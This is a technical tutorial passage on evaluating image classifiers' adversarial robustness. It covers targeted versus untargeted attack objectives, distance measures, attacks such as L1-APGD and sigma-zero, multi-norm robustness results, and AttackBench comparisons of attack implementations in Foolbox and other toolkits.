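The gap is larger on ImageNet because many of its 1,000 classes are similar. Kannan and colleagues give the example of two very similar dog breeds. A tiny change to an image may be enough to switch the prediction from one terrier breed to another, but switching it to "teapot" takes a larger change. If five of the 999 wrong classes are reachable within the perturbation budget, a perfect non-targeted attack always succeeds, but a perfect attack with a random target succeeds only 0.5% of the time. With ten classes and only one wrong class reachable, the randomly targeted attack succeeds 11% of the time.

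Carlini and Wagner measured the effect on undefended networks. They attacked every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and recorded the easiest and the hardest, along with a random target. Their L2 attack found these average distances:

| Dataset | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |

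A random target is 1.3 times as far away as the easiest one on MNIST, 1.9 times on CIFAR-10 and 3 times on ImageNet. The networks also differ, so the number and similarity of the classes may not fully explain these differences. Carlini and Wagner label their ImageNet results "untargeted" and "least likely", but write that they approximated the easiest and hardest cases with 100 randomly chosen classes. If so, the true extremes are probably further apart. The average L0 distances on ImageNet were 48 pixels for the easiest target, 410 for a random one and 5,200 for the hardest.

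The least likely class, the one with the lowest score on the original image, takes little computation to find and can stand in for the hardest class, but it may not be the hardest. On the toy classifier, "fox" has the lowest logit but the nearest boundary, so an attack targeting the least likely class would find a smaller perturbation than an attack targeting any other class.

Hard targets also expose weak attacks. On ImageNet, Carlini and Wagner searched for any step size that made FGSM work, with no fixed budget. FGSM succeeded on every image when any wrong class would do, on 2% with a random target, and on none with the least likely class. The iterative version succeeded on 100%, 99% and 98% in the same three cases. Someone who tested only FGSM with the least likely class would conclude that an undefended network was perfectly robust.

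### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues tested adversarial logit pairing on ImageNet with targeted attacks only. Anish Athalye and colleagues had recommended this because they thought an attack that swaps two similar breeds is not very meaningful. Kannan and colleagues ran eight kinds of attack, each aimed at either a random class or the least likely one, and reported the lowest resulting accuracy. At an L-infinity budget of 16/255, this was the 27.9% mentioned earlier, compared with 0.7% for an ordinarily trained Inception v3 network and 3.9% for their own version of adversarial training.

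The objective was hard, but their attacks took at most 10 steps of at most 2/255 each, too few to move a pixel across the full permitted range of 32/255.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a network from the defence's official code release. They first used the included evaluation code and found that increasing PGD from the default 20 steps to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. They then wrote their own PGD and ran it for up to 1,000 steps.

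| Evaluation at 16/255 | Objective | Steps | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kannan and colleagues | Random or least likely target | Up to 10 | 27.9% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Random target | Up to 1,000 | 0.6% |
| Engstrom and colleagues | Any wrong class | Up to 1,000 | 0.1% |

The targeted attack made the model predict the chosen class on 98.6% of the images. On another 0.8%, the model predicted a different wrong class. Those images are failures of the attack but also errors by the model, so anyone reporting the results has to state which they are counting.

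The first two rows both use targeted attacks, and accuracy falls by 27.3 percentage points between them. Accepting any wrong class lowers it by only another 0.5 points, so the stronger attack seems to account for nearly the whole drop. However, Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues that the 27.9% came from different models that they had not released, so the first two rows differ in model as well as attack. The drop from 20 to 100 steps on one network is better evidence of the attack's role. An accuracy of 0.6% also leaves almost no room for the objective to matter. At 16/255 the defended network was as broken as the undefended one, and at a smaller budget the choice of objective could easily have lowered accuracy by more than half a point.

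Engstrom and colleagues also objected to the choice of a targeted objective. A defence against targeted attacks is weaker than one against untargeted attacks because it has to protect only one boundary at a time. This is true even though an attacker who can produce any chosen class is stronger than one who can only cause some error. If the 27.9% had been correct, it still would not have measured how often the model could be made to err. The worry about similar breeds is fair, but a top-k criterion addresses it better than a random target does, since the attack still has to look for the weakest point.

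### Several targeted runs can beat a non-targeted one

In practice, running a targeted attack against several classes in turn often gives a lower robust accuracy than a non-targeted attack does. An image counts as fooled if any run makes the model misclassify it, so the evaluation is still non-targeted even though each run uses a targeted loss. Carlini and Wagner noted in 2016 that a non-targeted attack is a faster but often less accurate alternative to attacking every class and keeping the closest result.

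Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain why with a linear model that has one input value and three classes. Suppose the value can change by up to 1 in either direction, and a change of d gives these logit differences:

z_1 − z_0 = −1 + 0.8d

z_2 − z_0 = −1 − 1.2d

Class 0 is correct. Class 1 can't overtake it, since the first difference is still −0.2 at d = 1. Class 2 overtakes it at d = −1, where the second difference is 0.2. A non-targeted attack on the logit difference climbs whichever line is higher at its current point, so it succeeds if it starts at a negative d, but from a positive d it moves to d = 1 and stops there with the model still correct. Two random starts therefore find the error 75% of the time. One run for each wrong class always finds it, because each line slopes the same way everywhere.

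Gowal and colleagues built on this with MultiTargeted, an attack that runs PGD on z_t − z_y and changes t at each restart. They proved that on any linear model it finds the best perturbation with one run per wrong class, provided the set of permitted perturbations is convex, as it is for an L2 or L-infinity budget. They also tested ordinary PGD with two starts on a million random linear classifiers with three classes. It found an adversarial example in 96.2% of the cases where one existed, but in only 92.4% of those where just one of the two wrong classes was within reach. A robust model has few wrong classes within reach, so ordinary PGD will tend to miss more of its adversarial examples.

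Deep networks aren't linear, so the proof doesn't apply to them, but adversarially trained ones are fairly close to linear near their inputs. Gowal and colleagues compared the attacks by giving each one 180,000 gradients per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.8 million on MNIST.

| Model | Budget | PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry's adversarial training | 8/255 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES (a variant of adversarial training) | 0.031 | 53.70% | 53.07% |
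| MNIST, Madry's adversarial training | 0.3 | 88.21% | 88.43% |

The gains on CIFAR-10 are only about half a point, but they were measured at 180 restarts, when further restarts had stopped helping PGD. Gowal and colleagues also tuned PGD for each model and left MultiTargeted on fixed settings, so the comparison didn't favor their own attack. On MNIST, ordinary PGD did slightly better. They found that the MNIST network is far from linear near its inputs, so each loss has many local maxima, and using all the restarts on one loss works better than dividing them among nine.

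The choice of objective also changed a ranking on ImageNet. Two networks, one with added "denoising" layers, were both trained on attacks with random targets. The denoising network's designers had found it more robust than the other under random targets, and ordinary non-targeted PGD also showed a difference in robustness, but the two were equally robust under MultiTargeted.

Croce and Hein made the same change to Auto-PGD, using a targeted form of their DLR loss:

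targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (largest logit − average of the third- and fourth-largest logits)

The original denominator, the largest logit minus the third-largest, fails when the target is the third-ranked class. The numerator and denominator are then equal, so the loss stays at −1 and its gradient is zero. With logits of 20, 0, −5 and −10 and the third class as target, the new loss is −25/27.5 = −0.91, and it can still change. The new loss needs at least four classes.

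They ran the targeted attack once against each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image, and the non-targeted attack with five restarts. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet the targeted attack gave the lower robust accuracy for 35 of 36 models. On MNIST it gave the higher one for six of nine. Some of the L-infinity results were:

| Model | Budget | Non-targeted APGD | Targeted APGD |
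|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Madry's adversarial training | 8/255 | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| CIFAR-10, defence by Kim and Wang | 8/255 | 48.41% | 35.93% |
| ImageNet, adversarial training | 4/255 | 32.0% | 27.7% |
| MNIST, Madry's adversarial training | 0.3 | 89.75% | 90.57% |

Kim and Wang's defence looks 2.4 points more robust than Madry's under the non-targeted attack and 8.4 points less robust under the targeted one. Nine runs compute more gradients than five, which may explain part of the difference. It is unlikely to explain a drop of 12 points, because Gowal and colleagues gained little from adding restarts to ordinary PGD.

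Foolbox has no MultiTargeted attack, but a loop over targets does much the same job. With the model, images, labels, budgets and PGD attack from the earlier examples:

```python
import torch

scores = fmodel(images).clone()
scores.scatter_(1, labels[:, None], -float("inf"))
targets = scores.topk(9, dim=-1).indices

runs = []
for k in range(9):
    criterion = fb.criteria.TargetedMisclassification(targets[:, k])
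    _, clipped, _ = attack(fmodel, images, criterion, epsilons=budgets)
    runs.append(torch.stack(
        [fmodel(c).argmax(dim=-1) != labels for c in clipped]))

fooled = torch.stack(runs).any(dim=0)
print(1 - fooled.float().mean(dim=-1))
```

The second line removes the correct class from the candidates. The loop doesn't use Foolbox's success table but classifies the clipped images again, so a run that targets "dog" but produces "fox" still counts as a success. Foolbox's PGD minimises the target's cross-entropy instead of maximising z_t − z_y, so the results won't match MultiTargeted exactly. On ImageNet, nine targets with 100 steps each take 900 gradients per image and budget, against 99,900 for all 999 wrong classes. The nine highest-scoring classes usually include a near one, but not always, as the toy classifier's "fox" shows. It is safest to run the non-targeted attack too and count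 an image as robust only if both attacks fail.

These losses are less suitable for a claim about attacks that must produce a chosen class. Raising z_t above z_y is enough to cause an error, but a third class may still have the largest logit, and then the attack hasn't produced the target class. *Constrained Gradient Descent* (2022) proposes a targeted loss that uses the logits of all classes, and Auto-PGD found more targeted adversarial examples with it than with the other losses tested.

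## Choosing the distance measure

Two models can swap places in a ranking when only the distance measure changes. Suppose two linear classifiers each take two input values, and on the same image both favour the correct class by a logit gap of 1.4. The first has weights (3, 4), so its gap shrinks by 3 or 4 for each unit of harmful change in the first or second value. The second has weights (0, 5) and ignores the first value. For a linear model, the smallest perturbation that closes the gap has an exact size:

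smallest distance = gap / dual norm of the weights

The dual norm is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can change the gap. It is the sum of the absolute weights for L-infinity, the Euclidean length of the weights for L2, and the largest absolute weight for L1. FMN uses the same dual norms to estimate the distance to the boundary.

| Distance | Weights (3, 4) | Weights (0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 1.4/7 = 0.20 | 1.4/5 = 0.28 |
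| L2 | 1.4/5 = 0.28 | 1.4/5 = 0.28 |
| L1 | 1.4/4 = 0.35 | 1.4/5 = 0.28 |

The second model is more robust under L-infinity, the first is more robust under L1, and they tie under L2. These differences grow with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Suppose two linear models of such an image have weights of the same Euclidean length, but one spreads its weight evenly and the other puts it all on a single value. The model with evenly spread weight is 55 times less robust than the other under L-infinity and, ignoring the limits on pixel values, 55 times more robust under L1.

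### Units and conversions

The first version of Foolbox offered mean absolute and mean squared distance instead of L1 and L2. Rauber and colleagues divided each change by the input range, so that images with values from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 255 would give the same result:

mean squared distance = (1/N) · Σ (dᵢ / range)²

N is the number of input values, which is 3,072 for a CIFAR-10 image. An L2 distance of 0.5 on such an image is a mean squared distance of 0.25/3,072, or 0.000081. Multiplying by N and taking the square root converts this back to the L2 distance. The mean absolute distance is the L1 distance divided by N. Both conversions are for inputs between 0 and 1.

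These conversions work for a single image but not for an average of squared distances. Suppose one model has L2 distances of 0.1 and 0.9 on two images, and another has 0.6 on both. The second has the higher average L2 distance, 0.6 against 0.5, but the first has the higher average squared distance, 0.41 against 0.36. Anyone comparing an old Foolbox average with a new one needs the distances for the individual images.

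Image size also affects some distance measures. An ImageNet input of 150,528 values has 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. If every value changes by the same amount in both, the L2 distance is 7 times as large on ImageNet and the L1 distance is 49 times as large, while the L-infinity distance is the same. The L0 distance also depends on whether a paper counts pixels or values, since a colour pixel has three values.

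The usual budgets for CIFAR-10, according to Croce and Hein (2021), in *Mind the Box*, are 12 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity. The largest perturbations they allow, measured in each distance, are very different:

| Budget | Largest single change | Largest L2 distance | Largest L1 distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27.7 |
| L1, 12 | 1 | 3.46 | 12 |

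None of the three budgets contains another, so robustness within one doesn't imply robustness within the others. But a model that withstands every L2 perturbation of length 0.5 also withstands every L-infinity perturbation up to 0.5/55.4 = 0.009, or 2.3 brightness steps.

Some published results contain mistakes with units. One defence paper reported a robust accuracy of 55.0% at an L1 budget of 2000/255, about 7.8. Croce and Hein learned from its authors that the accuracy was for a budget of 12.

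### Scoring an attack in the wrong distance

An adversarial example found by one attack can be measured in all four distances, and each measurement is a valid upper bound, but these bounds can be very loose. If we add 3,070 inputs with weights of 0.001 to the (0, 5) model and raise its zero weight to 0.001, the best L-infinity attack moves all 3,072 values by 0.173, which is an L2 distance of 9.6. Changing only the value with weight 5 would close the gap at an L2 distance of 0.28. The L-infinity attack also moves the other 3,071 values because doing so doesn't increase the L-infinity distance, but those changes account for nearly all of the L2 distance.

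In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested an undefended network with their Pointwise Attack, which minimises L0. The attack adds black and white specks until the model errs, then resets pixels one by one for as long as the error persists. Its adversarial examples had a median L2 distance of 3.4, compared with 1.1 when the best attack was used for each image. At an L2 budget of 1.5, the network appeared to have a robust accuracy of 91% under the Pointwise Attack, but it had only 8% under all the attacks together.

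Clipping a finished perturbation to fit a limit is a poor substitute for enforcing the limit throughout the attack. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) combined the usual L1 budget with a cap on how much any one value can change. Attacks that applied the cap at every step had success rates up to 88 percentage points higher than attacks that ignored it and had their results clipped afterwards. Clipping discards any change above the cap, while an attack that applies the cap at every step can shift that change to other values.

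### L1 attacks and the limits on pixel values

PGD works poorly with L1 distance. The steepest step of a given L1 length changes only the input value with the largest gradient, so an attack that follows it changes one value per iteration. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2019) introduced SLIDE, which changes a fixed share of the values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients. It skips values already at 0 or 1 that the step would push out of range.

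Croce and Hein showed that the limits on pixel values matter more than this. No value can move by more than 1, so an attack can't use up an L1 budget of 12 on a single value. The steepest step that respects both limits takes the values in order of gradient size, largest first, and moves each as far as it can go until the budget runs out. Suppose three values are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.2, their gradients are −5, 3 and 1, and the budget is 1. The step lowers the first value by 0.5, raises the second by 0.4 and raises the third by the remaining 0.1. For random images and a budget ε of reasonable size, Croce and Hein calculated that this step changes more than 2ε values on average, so more than 24 for a budget of 12.

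Earlier attacks first projected the perturbation onto the L1 budget and then clipped the pixels to the range 0 to 1, which wastes part of the budget. For example, if two pixels have values of 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.4, and the proposed change is (0.5, 0.3), the projection gives (0.3, 0.1). The first pixel can only rise by 0.1, so clipping reduces the change to (0.1, 0.1), which uses half the budget. The exact projection applies both limits together and returns (0.1, 0.3), which uses all of it.

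Croce and Hein built both corrections into L1-APGD, a version of Auto-PGD:

1. It begins by changing a fifth of all values at each step.
2. After every 4% of the run, it sets this number to two-thirds of the number of values changed in the best perturbation so far.
3. If the number has stopped falling, it divides the step size by 1.5, down to a minimum of a tenth of the budget. Otherwise it returns to the full step size and restarts from the best point.
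4. It spends the first 30% of the run on a budget of 3ε and the next 30% on 2ε, and projects the result onto ε for the last 40%. The larger budgets help it find a good starting point.

They tested it on 12 CIFAR-10 models with 1,000 images each. The table gives robust accuracies at an L1 budget of 12. Each individual attack ran for 100 iterations, except EAD, which ran for nine rounds of 100. The last column shows results for an L1 version of the AutoAttack suite, which runs L1-APGD with restarts alongside two other attacks.

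| Distance used in training | No attack | EAD | SLIDE | Brendel–Bethge | L1-APGD | Suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 87.1% | 64.6% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% | 60.3% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 82.1% | 51.6% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 46.5% |
| L2 | 91.5% | 40.3% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 30.2% | 26.9% |
| L-infinity | 88.7% | 14.5% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 4.9% |

L1-APGD was the strongest gradient-based attack on 11 of the 12 models. The differences between attacks are still small compared with the differences between models. Training against L-infinity instead of L1 lowers L1 robustness by 55 points. The model in the second row, from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019), had a published L1 accuracy of 53.0%, 6.5 points above the suite's result. For another defence, the published figure was 59.6% and the suite's result was 7.6%.

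### L0 attacks and sigma-zero

L0 is harder still for a gradient-based attack. A value counts as one change whether it moves by 0.001 or by 1, so the L0 distance has no useful gradient. Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace it with a smooth approximation:

smooth L0 = Σ dᵢ² / (dᵢ² + σ), with σ = 0.001

The sigma-zero attack approximates the number of changed values with a sum in which a change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.1 as 0.91 and a change of 0.01 as 0.09. It minimises this sum divided by the total number of values, plus the logit gap while the model is still correct. On its own, the approximation leads to tiny changes in every value, so after each step sigma-zero resets to zero all changes smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises a little whenever the image is adversarial and falls a little whenever it is not. Unlike Carlini–Wagner, sigma-zero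 does not have to search for a constant.

With 1,000 steps per attack, the median numbers of changed values were:

| Model | EAD | FMN | Brendel–Bethge | Sigma-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial training | 48 | 24 | 89 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L-infinity | 90 | 26 | 16 | 11 |
| CIFAR-10, trained against L1 | 800 | 52 | 34 | 32 |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-18 | 460 | 12 | 7 | 5 |

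EAD, which is built for L1, needed between 5 and 92 times as many changes as sigma-zero. Brendel–Bethge came close to sigma-zero on three of the four models, but on ImageNet it took 232 seconds per image, compared with 1.2 for sigma-zero. Its results also relied on starting images from the dataset. Without them, it succeeded on only 15% of images for the L-infinity-trained CIFAR-10 model. Foolbox users can supply such images with `DatasetAttack`.

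Cinà and colleagues also found that sigma-zero outperformed attacks that allow a fixed number of changes in 17 of 18 cases. In *AttackBench*, which Cinà also led, sigma-zero came very close to the best result from all the tested attacks combined. Foolbox has neither sigma-zero nor L1-APGD, so a serious L0 or L1 measurement currently needs code from elsewhere.

### Six MNIST models under three distances

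Schott and colleagues, three of whom had created Foolbox, asked whether anyone had really solved robustness on MNIST. The leading defence was Madry's adversarial training with an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They compared it with five other models:

- an undefended convolutional network (CNN);
- a "binary" CNN, which first rounds every pixel to black or white;
- a nearest-neighbour classifier, which returns the class of the most similar training image;
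- their own model, "analysis by synthesis" (ABS), which learns to generate images of each digit and picks the digit whose generator best explains the input;
- a binary version of ABS.

"Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST" used different attacks for each distance. For L2 it used FGM, BIM, DeepFool, the Boundary Attack, the Pointwise Attack, random noise and an attack designed for ABS, the model it proposes. For L-infinity it used FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and a momentum attack. For both distances it also used adversarial examples made on other models, and versions of the gradient-based attacks that estimate the gradient numerically, because some of the models have no usable gradient. For L0 it used only the Pointwise Attack and salt-and-pepper noise. It kept the smallest perturbation found for each image and counted failed attacks as infinite.

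The table gives the median distance, followed by robust accuracy at budgets of 12 pixels for L0, 1.5 for L2 and 0.3 for L-infinity.

| Model | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 9 / 19% | 1.1 / 8% | 0.08 / 0% |
| Binary CNN | 11 / 38% | 0.9 / 3% | 0.34 / 64% |
| Nearest neighbour | 10 / 34% | 1.5 / 53% | 0.19 / 22% |
| Madry | 4 / 0% | 1.4 / 35% | 0.34 / 88% |
| Binary ABS | 36 / 82% | 1.3 / 39% | 0.44 / 77% |
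| ABS | 22 / 78% | 2.3 / 80% | 0.23 / 8% |

Training against L-infinity attacks quadrupled the median L-infinity distance but helped little in L2. It reduced robustness in L0, where changing four pixels was enough to fool Madry's model on half the images, compared with nine for the undefended CNN. ABS, by contrast, had the best L2 result but an L-infinity accuracy of only 8%.

The binary CNN reached the same median L-infinity distance as Madry's model just by rounding each pixel to 0 or 1. Nearly all MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so a change of 0.3 rarely moves one past the rounding threshold of 0.5. L0 distance counts how many pixels change, regardless of how much, so an L0 attack can turn black pixels white, and rounding is almost no help against it.

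Even for a single distance measure, which model looked most robust depended on the summary statistic. Madry's model had the highest accuracy at an L-infinity budget of 0.3, the budget it was trained for, but Binary ABS had the larger median adversarial distance. Schott and colleagues note that a budget of 0.35 would have strongly favoured Binary ABS.

Their results are upper bounds, and some were loose. The median L2 distance of 1.4 for Madry's model came from the Boundary Attack, which uses no gradients. BIM had found a median of 4.8, and Madry and colleagues had reported one above 5. The Brendel–Bethge attack later reduced the figure to 1.15, barely above the undefended CNN's. ABS may also be less robust than it looks, because its structure prevents attacks from computing ordinary gradients. Schott and colleagues proved a lower bound of 0.69 on its average L2 distance, but that is far below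 the measured median of 2.3. ABS also scaled poorly, with 54% accuracy on unattacked CIFAR-10 images.

### Robustness to several distances at once

Tramèr and Boneh proved that, in a simple task, one model can't be robust to several kinds of perturbation at once. Each input in the task has a label of +1 or −1, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and d weak features. Each weak feature is mostly noise, with a standard deviation of 1, but its mean is shifted slightly towards the label.

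Suppose there are 10,000 weak features with averages of ±0.03. Their sum averages ±300 with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time. An L-infinity change of 0.06 per feature shifts the sum by 600 and reverses its sign, while an L1 change of 2 shifts it by only 2. The L-infinity change can't reverse the strong feature, but the L1 change can turn it from +1 to −1. Tramèr and Boneh proved that no classifier has an average error below 50% across these two attacks, so none does better than always answering +1. The (3, 4) model, which spreads its weight out, and the (0, 5) model, which concentrates it, conflict in the same way.

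Real images may not behave this way, so they also trained networks. The "max" strategy trains on whichever attack raises the loss most for each image, and the "avg" strategy trains on all the attacks. They measured success by union accuracy, the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every attack considered.

On CIFAR-10, with budgets of 4/255 for L-infinity and 2000/255 for L1, models trained separately on each attack type reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against that type. A single model with no trade-off between the two could therefore have reached 66.2% union accuracy, which counts an input as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under both attacks. The "max" strategy reached 61.1%. The L-infinity model reached only 16.4% union accuracy, while the L1 model reached 53.1%.

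Results were worse on MNIST, where networks trained on L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks together had a union accuracy of only about 50%. This was partly because of gradient masking, which makes a model's gradients useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist nearby. Tramèr and Boneh found the cause in a network trained only against L-infinity attacks. Its first layer ignored pixel values below roughly the training budget, so a black pixel had a gradient of zero until its value passed that threshold. L-infinity attacks couldn't change a pixel by that much. L1 and L2 attacks could, but the zero gradient gave them no information about which pixels to change.

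This probably explains why the gradient-free attacks did so well against Madry's model. Pintor and colleagues later tested two gradient-based attacks on what appears to be the same model and found median L0 distances of 8 and 9, about twice the 4 that the Pointwise Attack had found.

### Multi-distance models in 2024–2026

Progress since then has been modest. *RAMP* (2024) penalizes a network for giving different predictions on two kinds of attacked image. On a small CIFAR-10 network with the usual budgets, its best setting reached a union accuracy of 44.6 ± 0.6%, compared with 44.0 ± 0.7% for Tramèr and Boneh's "max" strategy. Larger networks and extra training data raised *RAMP*'s result to 53.3%. The best ImageNet result was 29.1%, with budgets of 255 for L1, 2 for L2 and 4/255 for L-infinity.

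Union accuracy depends heavily on how the budgets are matched. These are *RAMP*'s results for the small network, trained separately for each set of budgets:

| Budgets for L1, L2, L-infinity | L1 | L2 | L-infinity | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 0.5, 8/255 | 48.4% | 66.6% | 45.5% | 44.0% |
| 12, 0.5, 2/255 | 59.1% | 64.9% | 73.3% | 59.1% |
| 12, 1.5, 8/255 | 51.1% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 37.1% |

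A different distance limits the union in each row. In the second row, it can't be L-infinity, because changing every value by 2/255 gives an L2 length of only 0.43, which is within the L2 budget. A model described as "robust to three distances" may therefore, in effect, have been tested against only two.

Newer papers report further small gains. *S2O* (2026) claims the highest union accuracy for the budgets in the second and third rows. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which routes each input to one of several specialised networks, raised union accuracy from 15.9% to 18.2% on CIFAR-100 and from 37.5% to 39.7% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

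Union accuracy, the share of inputs a model classifies correctly under attacks in every distance, can't be calculated from the single-distance accuracies alone. If those are 70% and 50%, the union accuracy can be anywhere from 20% to 50%, depending on how many inputs fail under both distances, as the analysis in *Towards Generalized Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training* (2024) implies. It can never exceed the lower of the two. *Generalist++* (2025) lists a "Union" of 55.67% for a model with 46.24% under L-infinity and 65.09% under L2, but that number is the average of the two, and the true union accuracy is at most 46.24%.

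### Objections to these distances

Many researchers object that none of these distances matches what people see. Brightening every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 is hard to notice, but the change is more than three times the usual L2 budget and eight times the usual L1 budget. The same L1 budget allows an attack to turn four black pixels white, which is easy to see in a 32-by-32 image.

Shirian and colleagues show that a perturbation's L1 distance determines little about its appearance. With an L1 budget of 20, L1-APGD succeeded on 89% of images against an ImageNet ResNet-50. When they also capped the change in each pixel value at 4/255, it succeeded on 85%, and the median largest change was 97% smaller. In some of their ImageNet tests, capped perturbations also scored as less visible on two measures of perceived similarity.

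A second objection is that attackers don't care about L2 distance. Someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter can rotate, crop or compress it, however far the result is from the original in L2. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, argues that real adversaries combine such changes, and cites a benchmark of 16 models and nine attacks in which worst-case accuracy fell below random guessing. Tramèr and Boneh had already tested one combination. Their "max" model for CIFAR-10 had a union accuracy of 65.7% against L-infinity attacks and small rotations and shifts. When an attack could split its budget between the two, accuracy fell to 56.0%. On MNIST it fell from 83.8% to 62.6%. Mixing L-infinity with L1 lowered accuracy by only three points, so the bigger danger seems to come from changes that these distances don't describe.

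The usual reply to these objections, which Shirian and colleagues also give, is that fixed budgets allow reproducible comparisons of attacks and models. Common perceptual distances rely on a neural network's features, so their values depend on which network is used. A better reply is that a classifier should not change its answer when a few pixels change or when every pixel changes imperceptibly, whether or not a real attacker would make such changes. A robust accuracy of 5% at an L1 budget of 12 therefore shows a real defect. The objections apply more strongly to high scores, because 60% at the same budget is not evidence that the model can handle a rotated picture.

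## The same attack in different toolkits

A paper that introduces an attack leaves many details to whoever programs it, such as the default loss, the number of restarts and what happens when a starting point fails. The same attack can therefore give different results in different toolkits. *AttackBench* measured these differences by running 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from Foolbox, AdvLib, ART, CleverHans, DeepRobust, Torchattacks and the inventors' own code.

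### The test conditions

The implementations attacked all test images of CIFAR-10 on five models, labelled C1 to C5:

- C1 has no defence.
- C2 has a certified defence.
- C3 comes from a form of adversarial training meant to protect against attacks not used in training.
- C4 has a defence that makes gradients unreliable.
- C5 combines adversarial training with data augmentation.

The stronger implementations also attacked 5,000 ImageNet images on an undefended ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained models. All attacks were non-targeted.

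*AttackBench* allows each attack at most 2,000 passes through the model per image. Forward and backward passes both count, so an attack that uses one of each per step gets about 1,000 steps. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once an image has used up its passes, the wrapper returns the correct class and a zero gradient, so the attack finishes without improving further. The wrapper also records the smallest adversarial perturbation found so far, and the benchmark scores the attack on that result even if the attack's code returns a worse one. For fixed-budget attacks, the benchmark searches for the smallest successful perturbation budget in ten runs.

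The tests used default settings for everything except the number of steps. Foolbox's BIM takes 10 steps by default, but in the L-infinity test it made 999 forward and 989 backward passes, which fits ten runs of about 99 steps. DDN, which takes 100 steps by default, made about 1,000. Foolbox's scores therefore mostly come from longer runs than users get by default.

### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest perturbation that any implementation found and treats it as the solution. On each model, ε₀ is the largest of these smallest distances, so it is the budget at which the implementations together fool the model on every image. An implementation's score is

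optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A) / (ρ · ε₀ − A*)

where ρ is clean accuracy, A is the area under the implementation's curve of robust accuracy from 0 to ε₀, and A* is the same area for the combined best results. An implementation that matches the best result on every image scores 100%. One that finds nothing within ε₀, apart from images the model already gets wrong, scores zero.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the best known distances are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Then ε₀ is 0.4 and A* is their average, 0.25. One attack finds distances of 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. Any distance beyond ε₀ counts as 0.4, so A is 0.275, and the score is (0.4 − 0.275)/(0.4 − 0.25) = 83%.

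The most robust image strongly affects this number. If its best distance were 4 instead of 0.4, the attack found 5, and the other three distances stayed the same, the score would rise to 99%. The score is therefore good for comparing implementations on one model, but it doesn't translate into percentage points of robust accuracy. The overall score for a dataset is the average over its models.

### Foolbox's best and worst attacks

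Foolbox comes out well if the user picks the right attack. The table compares its best score with the best of all.

| Dataset | Distance | Best implementation | Best in Foolbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L0 | Sigma-zero, 98.4 | No result |
| CIFAR-10 | L1 | PDPGD, 93.2 | FMN, 90.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | L2 | DDN, 92.9 | DDN, 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | L-infinity | Targeted APGD, 97.6 | BIM, 94.6 |
| ImageNet | L0 | Sigma-zero, 99.8 | No result |
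| ImageNet | L1 | APGD, 98.0 | EAD, 90.7 |
| ImageNet | L2 | DDN, 98.6 | DDN, 98.6 |
| ImageNet | L-infinity | Targeted APGD, 99.2 | FMN, 98.2 |

PDPGD is an attack in AdvLib that adjusts the trade-off between distance and misclassification as it runs.

Choosing the wrong attack within Foolbox lowers the score much more than choosing Foolbox over another toolkit does. On CIFAR-10, Foolbox's DeepFool scores 40.6 in L2 and 46.8 in L-infinity, and its FGSM scores 62.9. Foolbox also has an L1 version of PGD, which scores only 55.6 and is missing from the documentation's list of attacks.

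BIM did better than Foolbox's own PGD in both L-infinity (94.6 to 91.2) and L2 (88.3 to 79.7). With about 100 steps per run, both attacks can move the full distance the perturbation budget allows, so BIM probably did better because it takes larger steps by default or because it starts at the original image. A larger `rel_stepsize` is probably also worth trying when running Foolbox's PGD for 100 steps.

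### One name, several scores

The next table gives scores for the same attack in different toolkits, averaged over the five CIFAR-10 models.

| Attack | Foolbox | Inventors' code | AdvLib | ART | Torchattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN, L-infinity | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.4 | – | – |
| FMN, L2 | 53.9 | 89.3 | 90.8 | – | – |
| PGD, L-infinity | 91.2 | – | 93.2 | 88.2 | 89.4 |
| PGD, L2 | 79.7 | – | 54.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
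| BIM, L2 | 88.3 | – | – | 22.6 | – |
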